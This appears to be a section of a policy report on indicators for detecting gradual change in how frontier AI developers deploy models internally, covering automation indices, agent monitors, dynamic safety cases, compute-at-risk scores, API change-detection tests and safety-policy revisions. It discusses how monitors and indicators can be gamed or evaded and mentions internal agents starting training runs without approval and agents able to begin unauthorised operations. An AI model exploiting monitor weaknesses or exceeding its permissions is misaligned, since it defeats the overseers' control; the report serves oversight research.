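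Counting code is more objective, but it measures only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8)), because the other half is no faster. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's eightfold figure, started by Thomas Kwa, described testing product ideas faster but finding good ones about as often as before.

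### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The best known is the R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads".

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records. The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and no measured area of work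 had reached AL5.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the February figure shows that such an index can respond late. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by then, yet the index was close to zero because people still directed the work closely. In August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including at least 64% at AL3. A modest improvement could move much of the AL3 work to AL4 and make the index jump again. If Anthropic published the share at every level each time, outsiders could see work accumulating below AL4.

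Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might rate the work of similar models too generously, and a newer rater might score the same record differently from an older one. An outside evaluator could check for both problems by using the August rater to rescore a sample of February's records and having people rate some of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across developers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to monitor the figures.

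A company could also lower its index without changing how it works. For example, staff could record more of their instructions to agents, so that the same project looked more closely directed. Disclosing one percentage reveals almost nothing about the company's methods. The greater drawback is that rivals may see 26% as a target.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. It considers both figures conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers. A developer could easily pick a favorable week, so developers should agree on the dates in advance.

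### Pairing risks with controls

Risk managers in other industries often pair two measures. A *key risk indicator* measures how much danger there is, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Managers can then require an activity to stop if the risk indicator is above one threshold while the control indicator is below another.

Larch's agents run a million commands a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful, which makes ten a day. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones, one gets through each day. If the number of commands triples and both rates stay the same, three get through, but an official who saw only the catch rate would think that nothing had changed. The monitor would have to catch about 96.7% to bring the number back to one.

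Whether an indicator shows a change can depend on which control it measures, as Anthropic's figures for August illustrate. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. If the numbers of agents and flagged transcripts both doubled and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the monitor would still check every action, but people would read about one in 4,000 flagged transcripts instead of one in 2,000.

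A fall in the blocking rate would be as ambiguous as the drop in blocked requests on Fable 5.2. Planting sabotage attempts, as in Chan and colleagues' experiments, would help show whether the monitor was missing more, but a developer could plant ones that are easy to catch. A real developer would also have to estimate its error rate from rare events, whereas Larch's is known because it is invented.

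Even with good indicators, regulators would still have to decide what to do when one rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues don't clearly define when automation becomes excessive, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits.

Anthropic's safety framework has a related threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's study of the company, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met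 it.

METR's estimate doesn't show whether the acceleration exceeds the threshold, because its range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides. Its baseline is also March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already contributing to Anthropic's research, while the company's rule refers to a time before AI contributed much. The choice of models also affects the result. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

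### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a *dynamic* safety case, the developer ties the claims to figures it measures continuously, so it finds out quickly when a claim stops being true.

Suppose Larch's safety case claims that no more than two harmful commands a day get past its monitor. At first, one a day gets through, and the number of commands then grows by 5% a week.

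| Week | Harmful commands getting through each day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Larch approves the safety case |
| 13 | 1.9 | The quarterly report shows the claim still holds |
| 15 | 2.1 | A live indicator shows that the claim has failed |
| 26 | 3.6 | The next quarterly report shows that the claim has failed |

The live indicator gives Larch 11 more weeks to respond. An oversight body would benefit only if Larch had to pass the warning on.

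Charnock and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from Delaney and co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A developer would update its report on internal use whenever something invalidated its published safety case. Each report's length would depend on how much capability or risk had increased since the last one, so a quarterly report on a stable system could be short. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers report new privileged uses, even uses they think the existing safety case covers. Larch would then have to report that its agent can start training runs.

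A developer could weaken this system by making its claims so cautious that they never fail, or by raising the limits at each update. It could also leave out claims it can't measure, which matters because some of the most important questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, have no reliable live indicator. The thresholds could also reveal security details, since an attacker who knows how many bad commands a monitor misses has a better idea of how to get past it.

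### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes linking indicators directly to restrictions. The proposal borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Similarly, developers with riskier internal deployments would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter controls.

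The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most agentic system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of users and downstream systems it could affect, with 1 for the most widely deployed model. A model in a perfect sandbox would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models and would recalculate the score whenever a deployment's reach changes.

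Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly people have tried to break the model. For each group of testers, it multiplies the hours worked by a weight for independence and a weight for access, then adds the results:

Weighted hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Access scores 1.0 if testers can see the model's internals, 0.7 if they can fine-tune it, 0.4 if they have a less restricted version of the customer interface, and 0.2 if they have the ordinary version.

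The Alignment Robustness Score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or give it long tasks. Mehta describes the score but gives no formula.

#### The worked example

In the appendix, Mehta applies the measures to Model X, an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it can write to a code pipeline that feeds the company's products.

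The central estimate of ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the company disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the top of each range and gets 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which gives the company a reason to disclose more.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
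|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the company has not tested Model X enough. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. The company would have to suspend the agent's access to the code pipeline until an independent audit, block most outbound connections, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

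Now suppose the company had disclosed everything and officials used the central estimates. Model X would start below the strictest tier. If the company then connected it to more systems and its reach rose from 0.15 to 0.30, ECAR would double to 6.3 × 10^25. The model would enter the strictest tier when its reach passed about 0.24, though its training, autonomy and scores on tests of the model alone would stay the same. Officials might have trouble telling exactly when it crossed that point, because the original range for reach already extended to 0.25.

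#### Would it detect gradual change?

ECAR could catch the kind of change that tests miss if the developer promptly reports each new connection. But it scores autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If every developer doubled its model's reach, no developer's *R* would change. If a rival released an agent 40% more autonomous than the current leader, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and its ECAR would fall by the same proportion, even though Model X hadn't changed. Mehta considers this relative scale useful for overseeing the whole industry. To detect change at one company, officials would also need to calculate the score on a fixed scale.

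The testing measure can only rise, so hours spent testing a read-only agent would still count after it gained permission to write code. The formula also lets a company make up for weak independence with more hours of testing. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, which a national institute with full access could supply in 412 hours and the company's own staff in about 1,373. Mehta would discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses. Discounting old hours after a major change would also help.

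A fourth measure, the Capability Surge Index, covers the whole industry. It tracks how fast total ECAR is rising at the most important developers, their results on agent benchmarks, and any dangerous-capability thresholds they cross. Officials would have to respond to it publicly but could decide how far to tighten the rules. Because it uses ECAR, it could also miss a rise in autonomy or reach that every developer shared.

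Mehta recognises that companies could game the measures, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. To prevent this, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and audits with penalties for misreporting. Officials could then ask a company to explain any wide gap between the two scores.

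The proposal is untested, and its weights and thresholds are placeholders that a pilot would have to replace. The American agencies that Mehta suggests could run the scheme have no power to require these reports, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta concedes that the formulas could look rigorous without the conditions that make bank rules work, such as auditable accounts. For now, the scheme seems more useful as a reminder to record autonomy and reach alongside test scores than as a way to decide which restrictions a model needs.

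### Who should see the figures?

Developers have several reasons to keep indicators private. Details of how they use their models could help competitors, and details of their monitors could help attackers or a misaligned model. If one developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues also cite a concern that companies may examine themselves less closely if they must publish what they find.

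In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that more evidence exists but can't judge it for themselves.

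Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details through secure channels. Anthropic has already done a version of this, giving METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publishing a redacted one (METR, 2026). Some facts, such as which public model an internal one is related to, could become public after a short delay.

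Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies but obscure changes at any one of them. If five developers use equal amounts of computing power internally and one doubles its use, the total rises by only 20%. With only two developers, a total would protect neither, because each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

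The confidentiality objections are therefore much stronger against publishing detailed figures than against giving them to officials. However, Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities or pressure them. Mehta proposes legal limits on how the reports are used, regular renewal of the scheme by the legislature, and a ban on collecting model weights or user data.

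When reports are private, the public also has to rely on officials to check them. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. Those incentives may be stronger when an indicator can trigger expensive restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment in early 2026, which suggests that some outside checking is possible.

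| Indicator | What it could detect | How early | How a developer could game it | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internal inference | A shift towards privileged work | Within 90 days | Move heavy use outside the measured month | High: reveals strategy and may encourage a race |
| Length of unsupervised runs | Agents working alone for longer | Before harm, if reported precisely | Add token human clicks | Moderate: attracts scrutiny |
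| Human review of pipeline changes | Less human checking of future models | Before defects spread | Count superficial reviews | Low for the share; higher for defects |
| Permission list | New powers for agents | The day of the change, if shared at once | Use broad categories | Moderate: reveals workflows |
| Defects and subversion attempts | Weakening oversight or worse behaviour | After something goes wrong, often before serious harm | Search less or classify narrowly | High: damages reputation |
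| Staff surveys | Greater reliance on AI | At each survey | Change the wording or influence answers | Low for averages |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines replacing researchers | Slowly | Reclassify spending | High: reveals strategy |
| R&D Automation Index | AI leading more research | Late, unless every level is published | Change the records or the rater | Low |
| Paired risk and control indicators | Risk growing faster than safeguards | Before harm, if the error estimate is good | Plant easy tests for the monitor | High if public: helps attackers |
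| Dynamic safety case | A safety claim that no longer holds | As soon as the live figure crosses its limit | Set loose limits or omit claims | High if public: reveals safeguards |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Wider reach or greater autonomy | When the developer reports the change | Score autonomy and reach too low | Moderate: reveals training scale and connections |
| Weighted red-team hours | Too little independent testing | Before wider use; misses later deterioration | Add many hours of weak testing | Low for the total |
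| Alignment Robustness Score | Less consistent behaviour under pressure | At each test | Train the model on the tests | Low for the score; higher for details |
| Capability Surge Index | Faster growth across the industry | Weeks to a few quarters | Under-report the figures behind it | Low for the total; high for each company's data |

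## What can be detected without the developer's cooperation?

Most of the proposed indicators need data that only the developer holds. But anyone can query a model that is on sale, compare two versions of a published policy, score companies' documents each year or estimate a data centre's computing power. These methods reveal much more about a company's products than about how it uses its own models internally.

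### Testing a model through its public interface

Developers sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which return text without revealing the weights. A model's answers vary at random, so a different answer to the same question doesn't show that the model has changed. To run a two-sample test, a regulator collects many answers from each of two dates or providers and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

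Suppose an auditor asks Larch's model to name a colour 100 times in January and 100 times in June, and it answers "blue" 60 times in January but 40 times in June. If the model hadn't changed, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that something has changed. Real tests use many prompts and compare more than one word. *You've Changed* (2025) compares texts on features such as how predictable each text is to an older model. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

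Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made such comparisons famous in July 2023 with a study of how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could do the task. They found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first answer to the second. The original figures therefore showed that its answers had changed, but not that it had become worse at the task. A revised version of the study added non-prime numbers and still reported a fall, from 84% to 51%, so the model may have lost some ability too.

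In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested whether companies hosting Meta's open models served the published weights. They found that 11 of 31 services gave answers measurably different from those the published weights produce. Their test checks whether texts from two sources resemble each other less than texts from the same source do.

Testing this way can be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that ran benchmarks on five models every day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's own method is much cheaper because it uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. On these prompts it sometimes starts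 with one word and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

The auditor first sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For five of these, the auditor records 50 answers as a baseline and later collects three new answers to each. If nothing has changed and each prompt has two equally likely answers, all three new answers to one prompt will match a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks (¼⁵). If a change has left each of the five prompts with only one possible answer, the three answers to each prompt will match on every check.

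Chauvin and colleagues tried this on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. They scored each test from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of changed from unchanged models). Their method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best test, by Gao and co-authors, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The Chauvin method still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

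They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which showed it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The other seven changes are less certain. All the services were cheap, so the result provides little evidence about flagship models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first word.

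Telling a replaced model from an honest change of settings, such as adjusted randomness, a penalty for repetition or added standing instructions, is harder. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a service with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, and reported that their test outperformed earlier ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) found that both this test and the one by Gao and co-authors became useless once the paper allowed for a realistic range of honest settings. Neither test detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

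TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind *API-TAIL*, had to adapt the rival tests to compare them with its own. Its method first corrects for anything that makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, then counts individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. But in one setting that imitated ordinary users, it never caught a provider substituting the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for a regulator looking for gradual change, because successive releases are often similar.

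The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so nobody outside Larch could use it on Larch's closed model. An outsider could still use the tied prompts, which require only an account. A positive result would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was a new safeguard, a cheaper chip or a more dangerous model.

Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. A sensitive outside test might have prompted questions earlier, though a test that sends only a few requests can easily miss a fault that affects one in six.

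An auditor could test safeguards by sending the same borderline requests every week and counting refusals. This would roughly check claims like Anthropic's that blocked requests fell 55%, but only for the public version. Vetted customers may get different safeguards, and Larch's internal agent has no public interface.

### Comparing versions of a policy

Safety frameworks and usage policies are easier to monitor because companies publish them and anyone can compare versions. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework that any AI company published.

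Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower these requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

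Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but protecting its models' weights from theft by powerful states is now only a recommendation.

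The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes narrower commitments to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

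In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it judges the overall danger from its models. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress on them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either.
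- Governments had acted slowly, and the US federal government now cared more about competitiveness.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

These rest on the collective-action argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also rather negative at first. They worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic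 sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

On closer reading they became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, the footnote had already made the promise conditional, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

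The collective-action argument seems a good reason to make a pause depend on what rivals do, but a weaker reason for another change that Williams and Freund point out. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 only recommends such a case, and only at a higher threshold, although the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Writing the case would hardly have let a rival get ahead.

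Comparing the versions also shows how close Anthropic had come to the old threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. Version 3.0 removed the threshold 14 days later. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since a complete rewrite probably took months and Anthropic had published a separate report on the model's potential for sabotage. But an official who read only the new version wouldn't have known that the company had been approaching the threshold it removed.

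Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in 134 days. Version 3.1 clarified that the new research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not how productive researchers are. Version 3.4 specified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps progress steady. For example, if other obstacles halved the pace and AI doubled it, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. The threshold determines when the commitments to delay apply and when an outsider must review a heavily redacted Risk Report, so changing its definition can weaken several promises. Version 3.4 also reduced the minimum audience for unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

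Anthropic explains each of these edits in a changelog, and most seem reasonable. But comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a large total change here too, so a regulator should compare version 3.4 with version 2.2 as well as with 3.3. Anthropic's policy page has marked-up comparisons for several of the small revisions but none for version 3.0, which changed almost every line.

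Several groups track the safety frameworks and usage policies that AI companies publish. METR lists the frameworks and compares their common elements. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. In January 2024, journalists at The Intercept noticed within days that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Outsiders can therefore detect an edit quickly, but the company may have changed its practice months earlier, or not at all.

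### Scoring companies year after year

Outside groups also score companies' documents against a list of criteria. Repeated scores could reveal a trend that is hard to see in individual edits, as long as the same companies are scored against the same list each time.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives AI developers a score out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The method changed both times, so these averages can't be compared directly to tell whether companies became more or less open. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, whereas in 2024 the companies submitted reports and disclosed some facts for the first time. The 2025 edition introduced new criteria, including some on usage and monitoring, and added companies such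 as xAI and DeepSeek.

Adding companies to the index can lower its average even if no company has become less open. If fourteen companies averaged 58 and six newcomers averaged 20, the new average would be about 47. Anyone using the index to detect change should rescore the same companies on the criteria that all the editions share. The 2024 rise probably reflects more disclosure, since the companies published new information. The 2025 fall is harder to interpret without such a comparison.

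*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

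The assessment appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so it provides a baseline for the old policy. Comparing total scores might not reveal what Anthropic changed, because a framework that lost five points for dropping a pause commitment and gained five for promising regular reports would keep the same total. But Stelling and colleagues publish a score, a supporting quotation and their reasoning for every criterion, so a later assessor could find such changes.

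Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders need change logs to tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening of commitments. Several companies were already measuring risk relative to their competitors. The researchers warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic's new policy makes such comparisons more prominent.

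Other scorers include AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers safety practices well beyond the frameworks. Scorers may disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that companies may not keep the promises in their documents. A company could therefore raise its score just by improving how its documents are written, and it could improve its safeguards without getting credit until it described them.

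### Traces of scale and use

Some developers publish detailed usage figures. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of conversations with Claude, found that the share in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months in 2025. A launch announcement wouldn't reveal such a gradual change. But Anthropic decides when to publish, how to classify the conversations and which customers to include, and the studies don't cover its own engineers.

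OpenRouter, the marketplace through which Chauvin and colleagues found the services they tested, publishes how much text customers process with each model, without needing the developers' cooperation. But its figures cover only use through OpenRouter, so they omit large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. If Larch persuaded its biggest customers to leave the marketplace for a direct contract, its measured use would fall even if they used its agent more.

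Data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. These estimates can show that a company will soon have much more computing power, sometimes months before it switches on the chips, but not what it uses the chips for.

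Press reports about a developer's finances provide a little more detail. In 2025 Epoch AI used them to estimate that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Repeating the estimate every year with the same method might reveal a large shift towards internal work. But it wouldn't separate the work that AI agents do by themselves from training runs and experiments designed by people, because research spending includes both. The estimate also appeared about nine months after the end of 2024, much later than a quarterly report to a regulator would.

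Incident databases record what happens when a deployment goes wrong. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports and public submissions, while the OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. These databases include only incidents that become public, and their totals rise when companies search harder for incidents, so they are better for finding similar cases than for measuring risk. For example, an official who sees three intrusions through the same testing contractor knows to ask the other developers that use it.

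### What stays invisible

The table compares the four sources with the five dimensions of deployment, and adds internal deployment because it cuts across all of them.

| | Interface tests | Policy versions | Outside scores | Public traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Which models an ordinary customer can use | Who the company says may use a model | Whether it discloses its access rules | Some user numbers |
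| Tools and permissions | Tools offered to customers | Limits the company has written down | Whether it has written any | Little until an incident |
| Time without a human | Only in the tester's own tasks | Any limit the company has promised | Whether it has promised one | Occasional studies by developers |
| Breadth of use | Nothing | Almost nothing | Whether it publishes usage figures | Marketplace traffic and total computing power |
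| Safeguards | Refusals by the public version | Promised safeguards | How complete the promises are | Failures that become public |
| Internal deployment | Nothing | Promised reviews and reports | Whether those promises exist | Total computing power, but not how the company divides it |

When Larch's engineers let the agent start training runs without approval, an outsider watching all four sources would have seen the public model give the same answers as before. Larch's framework would have changed only if it had included a promise of human approval, and its score would have changed only if the framework did. Its data centres would have looked the same from above, since a chip uses about as much electricity whether a person or an agent starts the run.

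Of the four sources, only policy documents might have helped. Anthropic, for example, promises in version 3.4 of its policy to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it has already analysed. An outsider can check whether the promise is still in the next version and whether a new analysis has appeared. If none has, the outsider can't tell whether Anthropic found no such model, hasn't finished looking or has missed its deadline.

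## Would inspectors or evaluators inside the companies notice sooner?

None of these outside methods would have shown that Larch's agent could start training runs without approval. Someone stationed at Larch with access to its permission records could have noticed within days. Governments could send officials to do this, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, or developers could invite independent evaluators. By December 2026, developers had invited some evaluators, but no government had stationed officials inside a frontier developer.

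### The case for supervisors

Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start by reviewing regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results. If something worried them, they could ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

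He thinks this suits AI because many of the worst risks are still speculative, so governments can build expertise before they write rigid rules. Supervisors would also learn about capabilities a developer hasn't announced and how it uses AI internally. Companies would have some reason to be open, because cooperation could earn them lighter treatment.

Some advocates want continuous supervision, with a team dedicated to each company. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Software can check standardised data as they arrive, but it misses anything that doesn't fit the format. Supervisors therefore also meet regularly with people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and sometimes examine one subject in depth. At Larch, this could mean a daily copy of the agents' permission list, a monthly meeting with the engineers and a yearly review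 of the training cluster.

The three main arguments for this extra effort are that companies can learn to game predictable reports, outsiders take a long time to understand a complicated company, and safety can get worse between inspections. All three seem to apply to frontier developers. Supervisors might not have to work in the company's offices, though. The American agency that supervises national banks keeps staff at the largest ones, while British regulators mostly don't.

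The cost depends on the number of companies. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people. If between three and six American companies are at the frontier of AI, teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people. Governments could afford that, and financial regulators usually charge the companies they oversee. Hiring would be harder, since 120 people is close to the EU AI Office's entire staff. If dozens of companies could build frontier models, only the largest could have a dedicated team.

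Inspectors inside AI companies might still act too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did even though they could read its internal reports. Teams dedicated to one company can also miss problems that several companies share. Bank supervisors were criticised for missing such problems after the 2008 crisis and began examining the same subject at many banks. A team that knew only Google might have treated the Gemini intrusions as one faulty test, while a review of every developer's testing contractors could have connected them to Anthropic's.

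### What evaluators have done inside companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early visits by outside evaluators. In the first, in March 2026, David Rein spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring on METR's behalf. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious weaknesses he found. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff.

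This was a good result for one person, but it reveals little about how quickly an evaluator would notice a gradual change. He visited once, studied one area and had no earlier visit for comparison. The public report also describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem.

METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI in July and August to investigate how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They planned for two days but needed six, because they had questions about the data and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report. An evaluator who already worked at OpenAI might have avoided some of the delay,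 since the access agreements would have been in place.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR could read the internal models' unedited reasoning, and each company answered a detailed questionnaire. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that agents at all four companies could start small unauthorised operations but were not yet good enough at key steps to cause meaningful damage.

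The assessment lasted a month, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for detecting later changes. METR planned a second round, which could show a trend if METR asked the same questions. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that developers vary in how carefully they track their internal computing use, which suggests that some companies would struggle to supply good indicators.

### Seven choices that shape an assessment

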